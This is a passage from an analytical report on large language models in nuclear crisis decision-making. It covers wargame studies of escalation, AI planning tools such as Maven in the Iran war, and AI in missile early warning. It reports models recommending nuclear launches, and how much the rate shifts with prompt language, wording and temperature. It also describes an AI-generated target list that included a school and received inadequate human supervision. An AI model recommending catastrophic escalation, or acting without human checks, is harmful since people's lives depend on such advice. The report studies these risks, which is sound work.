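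In the version where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, its launch rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, the language made little difference (97% in English and 90% in Japanese). Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese in the version where the strike was pointless. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, launched most of the time whatever the language.

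Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet received the pointless-strike version with an added instruction to do all its reasoning in one language:

| Language of the question | Language of the reasoning | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

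The language of the reasoning mattered more. In Japanese, Claude often brought up the moral consequences of a launch or the deaths it would cause, though the question mentioned neither. When it used such words in English, it usually held back too, launching in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 runs without them. This doesn't prove that the words caused the restraint, since the model produces both the argument and the decision. Touchent suspects that the models were influenced by Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the victims of the atomic bombs.

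Between the two experiments, Claude's launch rate rose from 40% of runs in ordinary English to 93% when the prompt told it to reason in English, an instruction that should have changed nothing. With 30 runs, a measured rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate of about 25% to 58%, and 93% is far outside that range.

Prompting in Japanese had no effect on most of the models, so it shouldn't be treated as a safeguard. Prompting in French or Portuguese raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate in the pointless-strike version from 53% to 100%. A test in English therefore doesn't show what a model will recommend in another language. During a crisis, officials in Tokyo and Washington could ask the same model the same question and get different recommendations.

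### What reduces escalation

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, they should also work to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, tried this in July 2025 with a simplified version of Rivera's wargame. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, because they expected it to be hard to restrain and its developers had done relatively little to make it safe.

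They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran the game ten times with each change:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its aims against the adversary's likely reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
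| Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times across the ten original runs, and cut violent escalation by more than 80%. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature, because anyone can make these changes without technical training.

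The study shows convincingly that an escalatory model can follow an instruction to de-escalate. It doesn't show whether the model's advice improves, because it didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommended surrender would get an excellent score. A user could also reverse the effect just as easily by asking the model to be tough.

Lowering the temperature also makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. For a single choice, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:16, and the rate falls to about 6%. But if it recommends the threat 60% of the time, the rate rises to about 69%. Real models write out their reasoning first, so the effect would be less exact. A lower temperature would reduce nuclear recommendations in scenarios where the model rarely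 makes them and increase them where it usually does.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so the differences in its results can't come from a change of model:

| Study | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state in a single answer, with no score | Nuclear threat in 15% of answers, nuclear use in under 0.01% |
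| Payne, no deadline | Lead an invented state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead an invented state that loses if it is behind when time runs out | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent | Advise an invented state on the last move of a game, against an enemy that can't retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

Much of the gap arises because one study counts answers and the other counts whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had a 15% chance of being nuclear, about the middle of the benchmark's range, 99% of games would contain at least one nuclear choice. If every decision had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would contain at least one. These comparisons are rough because decisions in a real game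 affect each other, but they show how a model that looks restrained in single answers could still take part in a game that goes nuclear.

Threats and actual use also need separate counts. The benchmark's headline rate of 8% to 23% consists almost entirely of threats, Touchent counts only launches, and Payne's "tactical use" includes some of both, so the three numbers are not directly comparable.

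The reward for a strike varies even more. The benchmark doesn't reward any answer, Payne's rules give territory to the side that escalates further, and in Touchent's game a launch wins without any penalty. GPT used nuclear weapons more often as the reward grew and the risk shrank. Touchent's models launched most often even though they were advisers rather than leaders, so a model's role doesn't explain the differences by itself.

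Invented countries remove other reasons for restraint. Beta has no well-known cities and no allies, and Alpha has no doctrine against striking first. With real countries, models draw on what they have learned about each state's policies, which may make them more careful or, for North Korea, less. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own AI wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They say nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

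The benchmark is probably the closest match to a staff officer asking a chatbot for advice, because the officer asks about a real state and doesn't award points. But the benchmark doesn't test a crisis that lasts for days, which would involve many questions, often under a deadline. None of the four studies tests the systems that defence ministries use, which have their own instructions, documents and tools. Newer versions have already superseded the models they tested.

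### What human answers would add

Nobody has put the benchmark's scenarios to human experts, so it is impossible to say whether GLM's 23% is high. If experienced officials chose a nuclear option in 25% of the same scenarios, GLM's rate would look ordinary and ERNIE's 8% might look too cautious. But all eight models' rates would look alarming if officials did so in only 3%.

Comparing averages would not be enough, because a model and a group of experts could both choose nuclear threats 15% of the time but in completely different scenarios. That would be a much more serious disagreement than a difference of a few points. Experts could also advise both North Korea and the United States in the same scenarios. If specialists on North Korea chose nuclear threats more often when advising it, and the increase was as sharp as the models', the models' answers would seem to reflect knowledge of the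 country rather than a caricature of it.

Human answers would also put the models' inconsistency in perspective. A fair test would ask the same expert the same question again some weeks later, with the options in a different order. People would probably change some of their answers too. Disagreement among experts would not show the same kind of inconsistency, because each expert may hold a firm view.

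In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national-security experts in a wargame of a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. The study used older models, and its results don't show how the same experts would have handled a nuclear decision.

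Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large number of them. Recruiting that many would take real effort but is manageable. If 200 experts each answered 19 of the 76 escalation scenarios, every scenario could get 50 human answers. Those answers would show where a model's advice differs from what a president would otherwise hear. They wouldn't show which choice was correct, since no leader has ever faced most of these situations and experts could share a mistake.

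## What AI can add to war planning and wargames

AI can probably help most with the parts of a war plan that planners can check, such as whether a bomber has enough fuel for its route. Nobody has shown that AI can predict how a nuclear-armed adversary would react, which matters more in nuclear planning. Even so, researchers have used LLMs to simulate hundreds of wars over Taiwan, and the Heritage Foundation has cited the results in a call for more US nuclear weapons.

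### From an aim to a plan

Planners usually start with an aim that political leaders have set. They work out what it would take and write several ways to achieve it, called courses of action. They then play each one through against the enemy's likely responses and compare the risks. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into a plan and keeps it up to date. Nuclear planners do much the same when they prepare options for the black book.

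LLMs can already attempt most of these steps. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, is meant to draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to try it in a headquarters exercise that summer. Scale AI, the company behind it, advertises a 36% cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the figure to a "leading defense research organization" that compared planning teams with control groups and found the teams' work at least as good. *Media Monitor* doesn't name the organisation, so outsiders can't check the test.

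In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system wrote courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were viable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) cautions that the vendor had cleaned up the data before the software received the problem, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

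In that trial, "viable" meant roughly that the plan could work with the fuel and forces available. A nuclear option can pass the same test and still be a terrible idea, for example if the bomber reaches its target and returns safely but China retaliates against Guam.

LLMs may be more useful for auditing plans than for writing them. Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, note that US staffs write most plans in isolation and often reconcile them only in a crisis. A model with access to all the plans might detect that a Pacific plan and a European plan both rely on the same tanker aircraft. A planner could check this in minutes, so a false alarm would waste little time. However, people might stop looking for the conflicts the model misses.

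Jensen and Tadross also describe an early trial at a Marine Corps planning school, where students used an LLM called Hermes that developers had loaded with military doctrine and research on deterrence. It was very good at answering questions about doctrine, including the adversary's, though LLMs of that time struggled with distances and counting. Jensen and Tadross concluded that humans were still responsible for trying to prove the model wrong.

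### AI planning in the Iran war

The United States has since used AI planning tools in a real war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other data on one map. It suggests which aircraft or missiles could hit a target and compares them by distance, fuel and time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

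Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its LLM. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists based on damage reports. The system also generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

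Much less is public about planning at a higher level. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that officials have not disclosed exactly how they used Claude for operational planning or battlefield simulations. The public figures measure speed and volume, which are weak evidence of whether the software chose good targets or helped the United States achieve its aims. Klare also reports a preliminary finding by Central Command about the school in Minab. Intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and it ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error and thought the new technology was an unlikely cause. Either way, software that relies on an outdated map can quickly repeat the map's errors.

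There has been less of a push to use AI in nuclear planning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for the time being. They see some progress, such as in AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp consider a valuable first step.

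Tools for planning conventional strikes could still affect nuclear risk. Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so a ranked list of missile sites might include some of China's nuclear forces. Planners handling hundreds of targets a day could easily miss this, and Beijing might mistake the strikes for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war there did not test whether a staff using Maven would catch the problem in time.

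### Hundreds of wars over Taiwan

Wargames are the usual way to explore how an adversary might react, but they are expensive, and the best players are often too busy to take part. Partly for this reason, CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* proposes training models to stand in for those players.

Leo Keay, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, goes further by having a model play the whole war. In a RUSI article, he describes simulations of a US–China war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gives an LLM military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He repeats the process hundreds of times under varying conditions.

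His main finding is that a state tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before it is in danger of collapse. The strikes are usually limited and aimed at military targets. Decisive victories are rare, and most wars end in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining after severe damage. He calls this "optimal instability", because both sides have reasons to escalate and strong reasons to avoid catastrophe.

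Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, give the numbers for the Taiwan war. Robert Peters is the Heritage researcher who wants planners to use AI forecasts of China's reactions. The simulations followed a human wargame with 15 players in October 2025. A single model, GPT-5.1, controlled both sides and ran each of four scenarios 100 times:

- **Baseline.** China won 32% of the wars and the United States 21%. Another 24% ended in negotiation, 21% in stalemate and 2% in catastrophic escalation. China used nuclear weapons first in about 15% of runs.
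- **More US nuclear weapons in the region.** The US share of victories rose to 35% and China's fell to 19%. Chinese first use fell to around 10%.
- **An early US nuclear strike on the invasion force.** The United States won about a quarter of the wars. China also used nuclear weapons in about a quarter, and 13.7% ended in an all-out exchange.
- **A Chinese nuclear strike on Guam.** The most common endings were negotiation (37%) and stalemate (22%). The United States could do better by holding back its nuclear weapons and continuing to fight conventionally.

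Keay and Peters recommend a larger and more varied arsenal of regional nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to consider using nuclear weapons first, which they suggest may be the only viable way to make up for weak conventional forces.

The simulations support the first recommendation better than the second. Early nuclear use raised the US share of victories from 21% to about 25%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 runs per scenario, while the risk of catastrophe rose from 2% to almost 14%. Taken at face value, that is a strong argument against striking first. The evidence that extra US weapons deterred Chinese nuclear use is weak, because the fall from 15% to 10% could also be chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 700 runs of each scenario. The increase in US victories with a larger arsenal, from 21% to 35%, is less likely to be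 chance.

A share of 13.7% can't come from exactly 100 runs, so some runs must have been left out or counted differently. One side or the other won 53% of the baseline wars, which is hard to reconcile with the RUSI article's claim that decisive victories are rare. The article may have used a stricter definition of decisive victory or different runs.

### What human wargames are for

Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, object to the whole method of having language models play wargames. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that "large language models playing wargames provide data on large language models".

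Governments use wargames either to teach the players or to answer a question, and in both cases they want to see how people think. An admiral might ignore a warning because a similar one was wrong years ago, or a team might talk itself into a strike or talk its most aggressive member out of one. After the game, the players explain their thinking, and Panda and Reddie consider this discussion essential. A model can generate a reason for every move, but those reasons don't show what an admiral would have done.

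Players can learn from losing a wargame. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked the participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A report that 14 of 100 AI simulations had ended in the world's destruction would probably have affected them less.

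Panda and Reddie also doubt that models have learned a fair picture of nuclear decisions. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials voice their doubts in private meetings, whose records seldom reach the training data. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) thinks that even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

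AI can still have some uses in wargames. Panda and Reddie would use LLMs to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest what the adversary might do and search hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. Some seminars at the Army War College already use LLMs to help work out the results of players' moves, according to War Room (2026). An AI adversary can also train people. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes planned games in which US troops face an AI opponent in battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. The troops can learn from losing to the AI even if no real commander would fight the way it does.

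The objection is weaker as a defence of human games, which have flaws of their own. Players know that nobody will die, and games push them to act when a real leader might wait. Most games are run only once or twice, so the results may depend on who plays. Heritage's human wargame had 15 players, and a different group might have produced a different outcome. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, think it fairer to compare AI players with these imperfect human players than with perfect ones. They accept that games between models teach us mostly about models, but think this is worth knowing if leaders are going to take advice from models.

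Their own games also cast doubt on the idea that the training data explains the escalation. When the AI players set their own aims, they twice found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. Payne's models, which nearly always reached the nuclear level, were also playing to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't be sure what made the difference.

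Mistral 7B escalated when it chose from a fixed list of actions in Elbaum and Panter's wargame. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests for a free-form wargame by the CIA and its investment partner In-Q-Tel, the model often leaned towards negotiation, even when this contradicted the character it was meant to play. This is another hint that the game affects how a model behaves, though the two teams may have used different versions of Mistral 7B.

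### What a thousand runs can show

As with Peters's forecasts, nobody can check a simulated percentage against real nuclear wars. Keay agrees that simulations shouldn't be judged by how well they predict. He wants to use them to map possible paths to nuclear use, test theories against many scenarios and find fragile assumptions before a real war starts. Nuclear theory is based on a handful of historical crises and a limited number of wargames, and he thinks it is risky to refuse a tool that could widen that base.

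A single simulated run can be enough to find a path to escalation that planners had never considered. Suppose a simulated China fires on Guam because it wrongly thinks that a US submarine has sunk one of its own missile submarines. Planners could ask naval officers whether this could happen and how the United States might correct the mistake. They wouldn't need to know whether it occurred in 3% or 30% of runs.

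Percentages are much harder to justify. More runs reduce random error. For a share *p* and *n* runs, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 runs, a 15% rate has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. With 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points. But if the model exaggerates China's willingness to use nuclear weapons, all 10,000 runs will share the exaggeration, and the result will be precise but wrong. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher with a thumb on the scale.

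Keay and Peters vary the conditions between runs, including the strength of alliances and the leaders' appetite for risk. This can show which assumptions most affect the model's results, and a result that holds across all the conditions is more robust. But the overall percentage depends on how often the researchers choose each condition. Suppose the model has a reckless Chinese leader use nuclear weapons in 25% of wars and a cautious one in 5%. If half the runs have a reckless leader, the overall figure is 15%. If only a tenth do, it is 7%, even though nothing about China or the model has changed.

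The simulations are also less independent of the human evidence than they look. Keay writes that human wargames and political analysis corroborated the simulations' findings about the point at which nuclear use becomes likely. But he had already given the model lessons from human wargames, and in the Heritage study the model's instructions also contained the theoretical framework that the simulations were meant to test. If a model is given a theory and then produces wars that fit it, this usefully shows that the theory can generate a consistent story, but it doesn't independently confirm the theory.

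In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day and think it is quickly approaching their level. AI has beaten or matched strong players in games such as Go and Diplomacy, where fixed rules decide the winner. In open-ended games, players can propose anything and a referee judges what happens next. Matlin and colleagues found no standard way to measure how well a model plays over a long game of this kind. They also warn that the risks add up when AI is both player and referee, because there is less human oversight.

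Playing a particular adversary may be especially hard for LLMs. According to Payne's summary, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared LLMs with national-security experts, found that the models couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Newer models may do better, but a planner who asks for a cautious Chinese leader and then a reckless one should check that the two behave differently.

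Models can also repeat history when they should be reacting to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Planners would probably spot that, but they might not notice a model replaying the Cuban Missile Crisis with the names changed.

### When a simulated result enters a plan

Johnson's fear that imagined wars will turn into planning assumptions applies most directly here, because a number from a simulation can end up in a standing plan, where later readers can mistake it for a finding. According to Matlin and colleagues, militaries use strategic wargames to develop, evaluate and update operations plans, so wargame results already have a way into those plans.

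Suppose planners add a limited nuclear option to a Taiwan plan in 2027 and note in an annex that China replied with nuclear weapons in 10% of simulations. Two years later, a new team revises the plan and writes that "analysis indicates a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation". By then the model is obsolete and the officer who wrote its instructions has changed posts. In a crisis, an adviser tells the president that the risk is one in ten. Everyone involved has been fairly honest, but the president has been given a share of simulations as if it were a measured probability.

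Keay and Peters give a public example of the first step, moving from simulated wars to advice on weapons and first use. There is no evidence that figures from Heritage, a think tank, have entered an official plan. Keay and Peters also published links to their simulation data, so critics can check the work, whereas few could check a classified study.

Human games can mislead planners in the same way, as could a single dramatic result like Proud Prophet's, but a percentage based on hundreds of runs looks more like a measurement. Planners could reduce the risk by recording the model, its instructions and its assumptions beside every simulated number, and deleting the number at the next revision if nobody has rerun the test.

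### Experiments that could settle the dispute

League and Dawson propose starting with one fixed model and one scenario. Researchers would vary whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether the game sets their goals. A few hundred runs could show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. If most of it does, earlier studies have mostly measured the effects of their own game rules.

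Researchers could run a similar test on the Heritage scenarios with several models. If replacing GPT-5.1 changes the outcome more than adding US nuclear weapons in the region does, the simulations are a poor basis for advice about the arsenal. They should also remove the theory and the wargame data from the instructions. If limited nuclear war still appears at about the same point, Keay's finding becomes more convincing.

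Comparing models with people is harder but more important. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six recent models the same reading material and choices as human participants in four simulations run at US universities. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with how states behaved in crises between 1945 and 2015. The models' training data probably includes how those crises ended, which weakens historical tests. League and Dawson therefore propose changing the history step by step to find when a model stops reciting it.

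A stricter test would use a new human wargame that no model could have read about. Researchers would record predictions from the model and from human experts, then have perhaps 30 teams of officials play. If the model predicted the teams' choices better than the experts did, Panda and Reddie would have to concede that it had captured something about human judgement, at least in games. If it did worse, planners would have little reason to use it to simulate Beijing's decisions. Like any human wargame, the test couldn't prove how leaders would behave in a real nuclear war.

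## Whether AI gives leaders more time or less during a warning

AI could cut the time officers spend processing a missile warning, but there is no public evidence that leaders would use the saved minutes to think. Part of the delay comes from the physics of radar, which software can't change. Some officers who want AI in nuclear command want it so they can act faster.

### From the sensor to the president

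Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, trace the route of a warning from public sources. Much of the system is secret, so they infer some of the details. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Satellites, ground radars and aircraft watch for launches and send their data to command centres.
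2. Computers look for signs of an attack, such as intense heat or a ballistic path, and flag anything above a preset threshold.
3. Officers check whether a second, independent kind of sensor agrees. According to the primer, the US system issues an alert only when at least two do, though officers can start conferring on satellite data alone.
4. Decision-support software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive. It also compares the tracks with intelligence to help judge whether the warning is genuine.
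5. Senior officers review the result, check it against further sources and brief the president.
6. If the situation changes, planners revise the list of targets, which the primer calls adaptive targeting.

AI could help at almost any of these points. Near the sensors, it could filter out objects that aren't missiles. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that does this using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Further along, AI could combine data from different sources. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would link satellite, radar and intelligence data. Just before the briefing, an LLM could summarise everything in a few sentences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, early-warning sensors and decision-support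 tools will probably get AI first.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. But because each stage uses the output of the one before, a false track that gets past the filter could change the strike options presented to the president.

### Where the extra minutes would come from

Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks faster detection could give a president more time to choose between attacking at once, riding out the enemy's attack and doing something else. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, he argues that if a model can combine the data a few minutes faster than people can, "those few minutes matter a lot". Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear expert who took part in the same interview, expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning.

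An example with invented times illustrates how much time AI might save. Suppose satellites detect a missile one minute after launch, and officers need six minutes to assess the warning and get the president on the line. To launch land-based missiles before they are hit, the president must decide by minute 15, so he or she has eight minutes. If AI cuts the officers' six minutes to three, the president has eleven.

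Ground radars still can't confirm the attack until about minute ten, because the missiles aren't in their view before then. The president would have five minutes to decide after that, with or without AI. All three extra minutes come before radar confirmation, when the only evidence is from satellites. The president could use them to ask questions or bring in another adviser, but also to order a launch three minutes sooner on weaker evidence.

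The president might also spend the minutes AI saves reading the extra information it provides. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. A good summary would help, but it would have to leave some of that information out.

Participants in a February 2025 roundtable pointed out that nobody had tested whether AI was a better way to gain time than alternatives such as changes in doctrine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). For example, a president could adopt a policy of never launching on warning alone and rely on submarines to retaliate after an attack. This would remove the deadline at minute 15 and give the president hours instead of three more minutes.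 But many land-based missiles might be destroyed in their silos, which opponents fear would weaken deterrence. Still, a government that wants AI mainly to give the president more time should at least compare it with a change in doctrine.

### India and Pakistan

The closest thing to a real case is the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India's army used AI to combine data from many sensors, assess threats and review the previous three hours of events, according to General Sahni, an Indian officer quoted in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). Johnson similarly reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases in a recent crisis. If a tool shows that a convoy's movement is routine, officials don't have to spend hours arguing about it.

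Neither account shows that leaders had more time as a result, or that they used any extra time to hold back. A review of the past three hours is useful in a slow crisis but not in a missile attack, which would be over much sooner than that. Missiles can cross the border between India and Pakistan in minutes, so even perfect software could save very little time.

The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* reports that during the two countries' 2019 stand-off, an Indian official who feared that Pakistan was preparing to use nuclear weapons had the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, woken in the night. Pompeo wrote in his memoir that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other wasn't preparing for nuclear war. AI might have helped by checking satellite images of Pakistani bases, but the Indian official wanted somebody to talk to Islamabad, and those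 talks would still have taken time.

### Delay as a safeguard

A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 argued that slowness can calm a crisis. Diplomats and others who talk to the adversary work more slowly than machines and with more restraint. The panellist therefore worried about AI reducing "decision latency", the time between an event and the response to it. Most military discussion of AI treats this as a problem to solve.

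The argument is plausible because waiting often brings new information, which a president can't use after ordering a launch. If radar detects nothing ten minutes into a warning, that is evidence against an attack, and so is an hour without a detonation. Waiting also gives the adversary time to explain or reverse a strange move.

Delay works less well when a leader expects to lose something by waiting. The leader of a country with a few vulnerable missiles might feel safer firing them than waiting to see whether they survive. Waiting can also give an attacker time to finish preparing. The panellist's argument is therefore strongest for states such as the United States, whose submarines can retaliate later, and weakest for states whose leaders doubt they could do the same. Vaddi and the panellist both want presidents to have more time, but they differ on whether faster machines would provide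 it.

### How saved time gets used up

One worry is that militaries will use the time AI saves to do more things sooner. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers at a 2025 conference discussed how AI could support nuclear command, and saw faster decision-making cycles as one of the attractions. They also said that a machine would never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. But a staff can use AI to work faster, leave the decision to the president, and still ask for that decision earlier than necessary.

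In the first four days of the war with Iran, US forces struck 2,000 targets, which would have taken about six months in the campaign against the Islamic State, according to South Asian Voices. The comparison suggests that commanders who can plan faster will strike faster, and there is no sign that US commanders used the time they saved to deliberate. It doesn't measure AI's contribution, because attacking a state with large military bases is very different from hunting an armed group hidden among civilians.

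Another commentary in South Asian Voices describes the traditional path to escalation as detection, verification, political deliberation and execution. AI can speed up every step except deliberation, which still takes as long as people need to talk. As the other steps get shorter, deliberation starts to look like the cause of the delay, and someone will probably propose cutting it.

The adversary may also speed up. If China's planners can prepare a strike in half the time, an American staff that has halved its own assessment time is no better off. This matters more in the days before an attack than in the minutes after a launch, because AI doesn't make missiles fly faster. Fear of the other side's AI could do more damage than the AI itself. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists roundtable worried that states might assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected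 its warning system to automatic launch. A leader who believed this would fear that even a false alarm on the other side could start a war, and might want to act first.

Scharre and Depp found that the Pentagon was not giving much priority to AI in nuclear operations. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* therefore goes well beyond the public evidence when it describes the AI systems in all nine nuclear-armed states as designed to shorten the time between detection and decision.

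### What people did in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, whose sensors showed no attack, and concluded within about six minutes that the warning was false. Training software that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system.

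An LLM that summarised only what was on the screens would have made things worse. The simulation was meant to look real, so the summary would have been a clear and convincing account of an attack that wasn't happening. But AI with direct access to the satellites and radars might have noticed in seconds that their data contradicted the screens, and saved the officers most of those six minutes. The case supports using AI to check the sources rather than only to rewrite another computer's output.

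In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Chatham House, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was sceptical because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He decided that the alarm was probably false and didn't report an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

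This time the sensor was wrong, so rechecking its data would not have helped much. Petrov relied on what he knew about American strategy and about the equipment. A briefing that read "five missiles launched, high confidence" would have kept the number, a useful clue, but probably not that the system was too new to trust. A modern LLM might well have flagged that five missiles made little sense as a first strike, but it would have had information about the system's early faults only if somebody had provided it.

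Petrov's reasoning would also be less reassuring today. American and Russian planners now pay much more attention to limited nuclear strikes, so a warning of five missiles could be real. An AI model that had learned from the 1983 incident to treat warnings of small attacks as false alarms could dismiss a real one.

These stories are famous because officers doubted a warning and turned out to be right, so they are not a fair sample of how people perform. Nobody knows how many officers would have passed on the warning Petrov received, and in a real attack his doubts would have delayed the response.

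### How likely an attack is after an alarm

Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense, because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms. If a real attack happens on one day in 100,000, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other days will produce about 100 false alarms for every attack it detects.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 1% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives the exact figure:

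(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.98%

Now suppose that a second detector, just as good and completely independent of the first, also reports an attack. False alarms from both on the same day would be extremely rare, at 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The probability of an attack rises to about 91%:

(0.99² × 0.00001) / (0.99² × 0.00001 + 0.001² × 0.99999) ≈ 91%

This is why having two kinds of sensor is so valuable. It also shows how an AI summary could mislead. If an LLM summarises the first detector's data and reports an attack, it adds no new evidence, and the true probability is still about 1%. But a president who receives the detector's warning and then "the AI assessment" may count them as two independent warnings and believe the probability is 91%. Over those 274 years, this would happen about 101 times, and the country would be under attack in only one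 of those cases.

Real summaries would fall somewhere in between, because a good model might filter out some false alarms. If it filtered out half of them, an alarm it confirmed would still mean an attack only about 2% of the time. It would have to filter out about 99% of the first detector's false alarms before a confirmed alarm had an even chance of being real.

AI could do more good by improving the detector. If a filter cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, without missing more attacks, an alarm would mean a real attack about 9% of the time instead of 1%. But a filter that is too strict would miss real attacks, so its developers would have to report both kinds of error.

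The political situation matters as much as the detector. These are the results with the original detector, if an attack is more likely on the day of the alarm:

| Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, truly independent alarm |
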